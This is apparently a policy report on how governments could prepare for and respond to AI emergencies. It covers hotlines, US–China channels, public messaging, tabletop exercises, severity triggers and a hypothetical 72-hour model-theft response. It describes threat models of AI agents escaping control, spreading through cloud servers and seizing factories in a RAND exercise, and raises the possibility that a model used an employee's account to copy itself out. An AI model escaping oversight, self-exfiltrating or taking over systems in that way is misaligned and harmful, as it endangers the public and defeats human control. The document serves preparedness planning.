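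*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, is the most detailed study of how countries might come to cooperate over an AI crisis. It compares the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. It focuses mainly on the rules that countries agree on after a crisis, so its evidence about the first hours is indirect.

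Chatham House counts the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a success, while accepting that people still dispute this. Central banks and finance ministries coordinated their lending and bank guarantees. Chatham House gives four reasons they could do so: the crisis hit every major economy at once, experts understood how the losses were spreading, the necessary institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules but had to live with them.

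WannaCry encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of the NHS trusts that run English hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre shared information quickly and informally. By the evening, an independent researcher had halted the spread by registering a web address that the malware checked before infecting a machine. The attack led to reforms in Britain but very few internationally, because no international body had jurisdiction.

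The study cites COVID-19 as a warning. During the pandemic, governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not compel them to act.

By these standards, a theft of model weights looks unpromising for cooperation, because one country loses, another gains, and the suspect denies everything. AI agents spreading through every country's cloud services would be closer to the 2008 financial crisis, although bankers understood a bank failure much better than anyone understands a loss of control. I would not lean heavily on the four conditions, because the researchers drew them from only three crises and use the same crises to illustrate them. WannaCry also ended partly by luck.

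Chatham House's practical recommendations don't depend much on the theory. It wants private lines between decision-makers, modelled on the Cold War hotline, and standing contacts between technical experts. Allied countries would form rapid-response teams, which the international network of AI institutes could host. Diplomats would draft agreements ahead of time, as they did with a plan to cut the use of a group of greenhouse gases, which was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016. Allies would also jointly investigate incidents and name the culprits, as Britain and the EU did over a Russian cyber threat in December 2024.

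The advice on framing is harder to apply. The researchers want leaders to present an AI crisis as a shared international threat, since countries that see a common danger are more willing to cooperate. But in the first days, leaders may not know whether one of the countries they are appealing to is attacking them. They could begin with the problems all the countries certainly share, such as how to find the copies and which flaws to patch, and address who was responsible later.

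### The channels that exist

| Channel | Built for | Known use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russia cyber hotline | Asking about suspicious cyber activity before it escalates | None |
| Networks of national computer emergency teams | Swapping technical warnings about attacks and flaws | Flaws that AI helped to find, but no known case of an escaped model |
| EU cyber-crisis networks | Coordinating member states in a large cyberattack | The same |
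| International network of AI institutes | Comparing ways of testing models | Joint tests, no emergencies |
| US–China AI incident channel | Warning of serious AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026; no known use |

The Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963, carried text rather than voice because leaders speaking through interpreters could misunderstand each other. Operators tested it every hour. In 2013 the two countries added a way to ask about cyber incidents over a separate link built to reduce nuclear risks. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. Russia had already done most of its interfering by then, so the case shows that the link worked but gives little evidence about whether such warnings deter.

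Computer emergency teams have far more practice. The first was set up in 1988, after a student's worm crippled much of the early internet, and an international forum has connected such teams since 1990. Their members know each other and exchange warnings every day, so this is the obvious network to use for an AI-enabled cyberattack. It is less suited to stopping AI agents that have rented their servers legally, because the teams would have no flaw to patch and perhaps no victim to contact.

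The EU has one network for its technical teams and another, EU-CyCLONe, for the officials who manage large cyber crises, with a political mechanism above both. The AI Office, which receives reports of serious AI incidents, belongs to neither network. Its staff would have to decide that a report described a cyber crisis and pass it on, and they might not recognize a crisis in a report of an agent behaving oddly.

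The network of AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Its members have tested models together and have the right knowledge to respond to a loss of control, so Chatham House's proposal to base response teams there is sensible. However, their researchers compare test results and are not on call at night. Britain might supply most of the teams' staff because the American centre is so small and unsettled.

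Britain also wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to reach agreement on a proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). If governments sign it, the compact could at least settle what counts as an incident.

### Washington and Beijing

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. This channel did not outlast the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

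The US and China resumed contact in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Days later, after President Xi's state visit, both governments announced "a bilateral communication channel", which the White House said was for "SI incidents" and the Chinese government said was for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

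There has been little visible progress since then. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 10 November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks, but the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) did not mention the channel.

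These omissions matter more than they might between friendlier countries. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call and Beijing declined. A channel run by trade negotiators could also be suspended in the next tariff dispute, and a Treasury official who got a call at night would have to find someone who understood the incident.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled on the two militaries' regular talks about encounters at sea. The two governments would use it to agree on definitions, share routine information, set procedures for reporting incidents to each other, and review incidents afterwards. Xiao would start smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. That seems the better first step, because the two governments could do it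 in a week and test it every day. They could add the definitions later. The first alert needs only a few lines covering what is happening, which addresses to block, whether the sender believes it is an accident, and when the sender will call again.

Both governments have a reason to withhold an alert about an escaped model, because it could reveal a model that the other side did not know existed. But the other side may soon find the model on its own servers anyway.

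### What to tell the public

After two days of contradictory statements about Three Mile Island, officials agreed on who would speak about what. Harold Denton of the NRC spoke about the reactor, the governor about evacuation and the White House about federal help. A similar split would suit an AI emergency. A technical official could explain what the model is doing, and an elected leader could defend decisions such as a shutdown. The developer has to tell its customers what has stopped working, but it should not be the only source on how severe the incident is, since BP's first figures for the Deepwater Horizon oil leak were far too low.

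People will ask leaders what caused the incident before anyone knows. On 4 October 2001, the day a laboratory confirmed the first case in the anthrax attacks, Health Secretary Tommy Thompson said that the case appeared to be isolated, that there was no evidence of terrorism, and that the patient had drunk from a stream. Letters had already infected other people. During WannaCry, British leaders also spoke before they knew the source, but they said only that the attack was global and not aimed at the health service. They based this on the infections abroad, and it proved correct.

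Officials can say what they have seen, what they don't yet know, what people should do, and when they will speak again. Many worry that people will trust them less if they admit ignorance. But in experiments that van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, giving a range around a number barely reduced people's trust in it, while vague verbal hedging reduced trust more. This suggests that "between 200 and 400 servers" is better than "an unknown number of servers, possibly more than we think".

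An AI incident complicates public communication because the agents or the thief may be reading the news. If companies plan to suspend every known copy at noon, they need the government to stay quiet until just after that. Longer secrecy is hard to defend. At Fukushima, some residents fled along the path of the fallout, and even a rough forecast could have helped them.

### Would people panic?

Officials often withhold bad news because they expect panic. Disaster researchers have looked for panic since the 1950s and have rarely found it. After the London bombings of 2005, the psychologist John Drury and colleagues collected survivors' accounts and found that people trapped underground had mostly helped one another.

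Officials' fear that the public will panic can do more harm than the public's actual behavior. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess call this "elite panic". After Hurricane Katrina, the mayor of New Orleans took about 1,500 police officers off search and rescue to deal with looting, when many of the reports of violence were false or exaggerated.

During the Three Mile Island accident, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left, most of them driving to stay with friends or relatives. They overreacted to the radiation, but leaving was fairly reasonable after officials had contradicted each other for two days.

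The research is less reassuring about money and supplies. Drivers who filled up after the Colonial Pipeline attack emptied petrol stations that would otherwise have had enough fuel. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Neither run required panic, because each person did better by getting there early. If AI agents disrupted a bank, telling people to stay calm would probably achieve little. Guaranteeing their deposits would remove the reason to hurry, so the finance ministry should have a guarantee ready before officials speak on television.

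### Proving that a message is real

In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing when contacting three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Nothing came of it, but a similar call to Beijing or Tokyo in the Taiwan scenario might be much more dangerous.

Officials can easily check who is calling. They can hang up and ring back on a number they already hold, or ask for a word agreed in person. The public can't do either, but a government could attach a digital signature to its statements, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. Few people would check it, but broadcasters and phone companies could do so for them. Relying on signatures alone would be unwise, given the weaknesses in cryptography that AI models found in 2026.

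Official alert systems can also be used to spread false warnings. In 2013, hackers broke into the equipment of several American television stations and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado showed that fake phone masts could send false emergency alerts to most of a stadium. People who receive a strange alert tend to look for a second source, so the same message should appear simultaneously on phones, radio, television and government websites, with no link to click and no request for money or passwords. If a station or website doesn't carry the message, people then have reason to suspect that something is wrong.

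Some of the channels governments use to reach the public may be down. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, mobile networks failed within hours and people gathered around car and battery-powered radios to hear the news. Spain's prime minister said that evening that no cause had been ruled out. In the United States, FEMA has equipped several dozen radio stations with generators and fuel. They can reach more than 90% of the population, but only people who still own a radio can hear them.

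## What would a workable response plan contain, and what have rehearsals shown?

Outside researchers have run most of the public rehearsals of AI emergencies, usually as tabletop exercises. Participants have tended to get stuck because they could not tell who or what was behind an attack and had no plan to follow in the meantime. A workable plan would settle some questions in advance and give officials useful things to do while other questions were still open.

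### A robot insurgency in two hours

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence) has run hundreds of simulated crises. AGI is a disputed term that usually means AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. In a typical "Day After AGI" exercise, 10 to 16 people play the National Security Council's Principals Committee and have two hours to agree on advice for the president.

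*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, starting in spring 2025. In it, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and they do not communicate.

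In the first half, the players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt any Chinese move around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A president would struggle to mobilise against China while also asking for its help.

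The players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups also wanted to shut machines down, but they did not know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off. They fell back on Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad for deciding what to shut down first. Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

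Players in every run called for faster ways to trace an attack, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a real need because the scenario withheld the culprit's identity. RAND may give players faster tracing in future runs to see whether it helps. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the last run.

### Other rehearsals

RAND has also run a biological scenario, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and several states and groups race to make similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people trying to misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help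 in any outbreak.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials had to respond to criminals using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The officials' own government had funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure. The officials also had to rely on the company's account of how dangerous the model was, and they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, so pressure on the developer no longer helped much.

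The US government's exercises have mostly dealt with cyberattacks. CISA held its first in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the second, which tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The playbook would help more after someone hacked an AI system than if an AI agent that nobody had hacked began renting servers.

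In April 2026, the Army rehearsed a fictional Indo-Pacific crisis with more than a dozen technology and security companies to learn where to invest in automated cyber defence (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). In July, members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026).

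AI companies are also rehearsing for a catastrophe, but they seem to be worried about its political consequences. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately been working through those consequences, according to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the resulting laws. OpenAI said it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

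It is reasonable for a company to prepare for the politics of a disaster, but a government planner would rather know whether the same executives have practised withdrawing a model while keeping it running for hospitals. The Axios report gives no sign that they have.

### What can a tabletop exercise prove?

Tabletop exercises are good at revealing gaps in preparation. If 15 senior officials in an exercise cannot say who may order a data centre to shut down, that gap would also exist in a real crisis. At an April 2025 simulation in Washington of a possible loss of control at an AI company, participant Peter Huang said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes him as adding that a plan covering every possible threat seemed impossible to write.

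Success in a tabletop exercise proves much less. Players can agree in two minutes to suspend 300 accounts, but the discussion doesn't test whether the cloud companies would do it. An exercise also can't show how likely its scenario is, since the designers chose the plot. Girven writes that the goal of RAND's series is "not prediction but preparedness".

Some parts of a plan need a practical test. An official can call every developer's emergency number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and count how many people answer. A cloud company can set up 50 harmless test accounts and time how long its staff take to find and freeze them. Because several exercises have already found the same gaps, these drills would probably teach a government more than a robot insurgency scenario would.

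The lessons also have to reach someone who can use them. COVID-19 arrived before anyone had fixed the problems exposed by the Crimson Contagion exercise. GAO found in 2020 that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of disasters from 2017 to 2019 and had no formal way to track corrections, according to HSToday. Homeland Security has since set up a tracking system.

### The main proposals

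In 2024 Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, many of them aimed at helping the government notice trouble sooner. Officials would regularly interview developers' employees, government auditors would work inside the companies, and a hotline would have staff trained to recognise an AI emergency. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security officials. The government would also write response plans with triggers and hold regular drills.

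*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also calls for contingency plans and regular exercises with companies, but would put less pressure on developers. It recommends that the government first strengthen voluntary information sharing and prepare a mandatory system in case the voluntary one proves inadequate. CAISI would become the lead agency for AI risks, supported by a working group under the National Security Council and the president's science office. Both proposals recommend that the United States talk to other countries about AI emergencies before one happens.

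Companies disclosed the incidents of 2026 voluntarily, but often weeks or months late, which supports Wasil and colleagues' more intrusive approach. An auditor inside Anthropic might not have found the visa applications any sooner, though, since the company already had the transcripts and had not read them. CNAS's choice of CAISI looks weaker than it did in 2025, given the centre's troubles since then.

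*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), a more recent proposal, deals with what everyone would do after the alarm. It recommends precommitment, which means deciding in advance how to respond to a particular event and telling the others involved. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would give the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. A public authority would compare the plans and keep the sensitive details confidential.

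The comparison is the most valuable part. For example, a developer might expect a cloud company to freeze suspicious accounts within an hour, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks sensible on its own, and without the registry the companies might not discover the conflict until the emergency.

Companies have reasons to resist fixed triggers, which limit their freedom to decide later and, if badly chosen, could force them to act on a false alarm or let real harm build up. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans, for instance with easier access to government contracts, and making companies put up a bond that they lose if they fail to act on their own triggers. A company could protect its bond by choosing a trigger that almost nothing would set off, so the authority would need the power to reject such a plan. A registry without bonds would be easier to start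 and would still expose conflicting assumptions.

Governments have adopted little of this so far. CISA has its playbook, and Emil Michael is building the federal reporting channel. NIST and CAISI plan two workstreams on incident response, one covering attacks on AI systems and the other covering misuse and malfunctions that threaten national security or public safety. The second would fill the larger gap. No public American plan yet contains triggers for an AI emergency or names a lead for responding to loss of control.

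### Levels and triggers

A plan needs a few severity levels, each with a trigger that an official can check. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose that three kinds of event should always trigger an alert, even if nobody has been hurt: the theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, and a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They borrowed the idea from international health rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

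They also group incidents that have the same cause, such as many small attacks made with one jailbreak. European banking rules already do this for computer failures. The researchers tried their criteria on ten past incidents and decided that five needed international coordination, two needed an alert and three needed no international response. The test was small and the researchers were testing their own criteria, but most proposals have been tested less.

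The table gives an illustrative set of levels for the United States. A minor step requires little evidence, and a disruptive one requires much more.

| Level | Trigger | Immediate steps | Who authorises them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | One credible report of any of the three events above, or of a major AI-enabled attack | Preserve logs, name a lead agency, put specialists on a call with the developer | White House duty officer |
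| 2. Confirmed incident | Independent evidence, such as a cloud company finding the stolen file | Suspend identified accounts, call up reserve experts, warn likely targets and other governments | Lead agency |
| 3. National emergency | Copies or victims keep increasing, or essential services fail | Shut down a model or part of a cloud for up to 72 hours | A named senior official, then a judge for any extension |
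| 4. Last resort | Level 3 measures have failed and mass deaths are likely | Restrict networks or power across a wide area | President |

Some of these steps would need new legal powers, especially at level 3. An official should also be able to skip levels, so that the response to an attack that blacks out three states is not held at level 1 for an hour.

### The rest of the plan

The plan should name a lead for each of the four cases and one office to take incidents that nobody can classify. It should also include pre-drafted orders that lawyers have checked, with blanks for the company, the model and the time limit. A lawyer who has to find the right statute during an emergency may choose a bad one, as Commerce arguably did in June 2026 even with more time.

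The contact list should cover the developers, the largest cloud and payment companies, power and hospital operators, and the emergency contacts of other governments. Each person listed needs a deputy and a second means of communication. One group in the robot exercise pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary phone and internet systems, so some contacts need a radio or satellite phone.

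The plan should name reserve experts, list their clearances and any shares they own, and track who is away. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, lists nine topics that an AI incident policy should address. Two that are easy to forget are when to watch a suspicious system rather than interrupt it, and how to reproduce an incident so that investigators can verify what happened.

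Finally, the plan should state when the emergency ends, because otherwise a cautious official could always find a reason to keep a restriction for another week. For agents outside human control, the condition might be that two independent teams have found no new copies for 14 days. Stolen weights have no equivalent end point while the copy is missing, so officials could lift the temporary restrictions, move the case to a permanent team and set a date to review it.

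### Acting before anyone is sure

At levels 3 and 4, officials may have to decide before they know whether the threat is real. A simple rule is to act when the probability that the threat is real, multiplied by the harm the action would prevent, exceeds the harm and expense of acting.

These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose there is a 2% chance that copies of a stolen model in one part of a company's cloud are about to attack the power grid. Closing that part of the cloud for three days would cost $2 billion whether or not the threat is real, and would avert $250 billion of harm if it is. The expected benefit is 2% of $250 billion, or $5 billion, so the closure is worthwhile, as it would be at any probability above 0.8%.

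| What changes | Expected benefit | Cost | Close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| The probability is 0.5% | $1.25 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The closure would avert only $50 billion of harm | $1 billion | $2 billion | No |
| Hospitals and banks depend on the service, which raises the cost | $5 billion | $6 billion | No |

At 2%, about 49 of every 50 closures would be false alarms. Ordering them is still worthwhile under the rule, because 50 closures would cost $100 billion and the one that was needed would save $250 billion. But each false alarm may make the next closure less effective. If sceptical companies complied so slowly that a closure averted only 30% of the original harm, its expected benefit would fall to $1.5 billion, less than its $2 billion cost, and officials should no longer order it.

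Even if immediate action passes the test, waiting might be better. Acting now has a net expected benefit of $3 billion. Suppose investigators could find out within a day whether the threat was real, so that officials would pay for the closure only if it was. If a closure tomorrow would still avert $200 billion, waiting is worth about $4 billion and is the better choice. But if the copies spread in the meantime and a closure tomorrow would avert only $100 billion, waiting is worth about $2 billion and officials should act now.

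A cheaper step can also change the answer. Suspending the few accounts already identified might prevent $150 billion of the harm at almost no cost. Closing the rest would then prevent only the remaining $100 billion, and 2% of that is $2 billion, which is no more than the closure costs.

Experts will disagree about the probability. If one says 0.1% and another says 10%, the average is about 5%, which mostly reflects the second estimate. It is more useful to ask what evidence would move either expert across the 0.8% threshold, and to look for that first. If there isn't time, the official has to decide whose judgement to trust, which can't be done by calculation.

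The rule also becomes unreliable when the imagined disaster is large enough. If the possible harm is $100 trillion, a probability of 0.002% would justify the same $2 billion closure, and nobody can distinguish 0.002% from zero in the middle of a crisis. This is a good reason to keep the triggers, which require specific evidence before anyone does the calculation. Mengesha favours planning methods for finding actions that work across many possible futures. The no-regret steps in RAND's exercise are actions of this kind, and officials can take them without agreeing on an estimate.

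### The first 72 hours

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an alarm at an American developer shows a large amount of data leaving the servers that hold an unreleased model. An engineer cuts the connection and calls the government's emergency number.

By 2:30, the White House duty officer has declared level 1 and named the FBI as lead, because theft is the most likely explanation. The officer sends the developer a prepared order to preserve its logs. At 3:00, the FBI, CISA, a CAISI tester and two of the developer's engineers join a call. They first agree on who will write down decisions.

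At 8:00 the engineers find an earlier transfer, from Thursday. Together the two transfers contain the whole model. Both came from the account of an employee who says he was asleep. He may be lying, a foreign intelligence service may have his password, or the model may have used the account itself. The team starts with steps that make sense in all three cases. The developer disables the account and blocks outgoing transfers from its other models, and cloud companies begin searching for the file.

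By early afternoon, 12 reserve experts have joined. Half read logs and the rest test a version of the model without safeguards. The testers discover that it is very good at finding flaws in power-grid software, so CISA starts giving grid operators a list of updates to install.

At 8 p.m., a cloud company finds the file in 30 accounts in its Virginia data centres. This is the independent evidence that level 2 requires. Some officials want to close all the company's Virginia services in case there are more copies. The CAISI tester puts the chance of an imminent attack on the grid at 2%, and an FBI analyst puts it at 0.3%. The group agrees to freeze the 30 accounts at once and keep their contents. They also keep the order to close everything ready for a signature, and write down that they will use it if matching accounts appear again within 12 hours.

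On Sunday morning, the frozen servers show that a person had been giving the model instructions and had sent a copy of it to an address abroad. The model therefore probably did not escape by itself. The FBI continues to lead the response at home, and the National Security Council takes over decisions about the foreign copy. When a reporter calls that afternoon, the government confirms that someone has stolen an AI model, says that it knows of no damage, and tells businesses which updates to install.

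By 2 a.m. on Tuesday, 72 hours after the alarm, the developer has reopened most of its systems. Nobody has recovered the foreign copy, so a small team keeps the case open, and officials schedule a review for two weeks later.

This version of events is favourable, because developers in 2026 were much slower to notice what their agents had done. If the developer had missed the alarm, the plan would have started long after the thief had gone. It would still have saved time, because nobody would have had to spend Saturday finding phone numbers and arguing about who was in charge.

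### A special plan or a stronger society?

Some experts would put much of the effort into general resilience. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI accidents may become a normal part of life. The argument builds on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems will have some accidents whatever precautions people take. Adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems should make accidents more common. Countries that recover well would then keep more of AI's benefits, even if others developed the technology first.

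This helps in more situations than a plan for particular scenarios would. A hospital with paper records and a working generator can survive a cyberattack, a storm or an AI incident that nobody foresaw. The players in the robot exercise also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. A plan specific to AI could easily become outdated and go unread.

But resilience is expensive and slow to build, and the agencies that would provide it are under strain. GAO reports that in fiscal year 2025 FEMA withdrew its strategic plan and lost more than 4,300 employees, 55% more than left the year before. General preparations also don't solve some AI problems. A generator won't help responders find copies of a model on rented servers, and an experienced disaster manager may not know which engineer can explain the model's logs.

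The two approaches compete for money less than they seem to, because a dedicated plan is cheap. It could be a short annex to existing cyber and disaster plans, covering only what they lack: the triggers, who leads the response to AI agents outside human control, draft orders, and the developers' phone numbers. Most of the money could then go to backups, hospitals and emergency staff, which would be useful in any disaster.

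The United States could test this without organising a new exercise. Its current National Level Exercise, a large drill that began in April 2026 and ends in 2027, already concerns cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The participants named by Legis1, a congressional news service, include federal agencies, Colorado and a trade group for electricity companies, but no AI developer. FEMA could invite a developer before the exercise ends and have the fictional terrorists in the scenario use its model.
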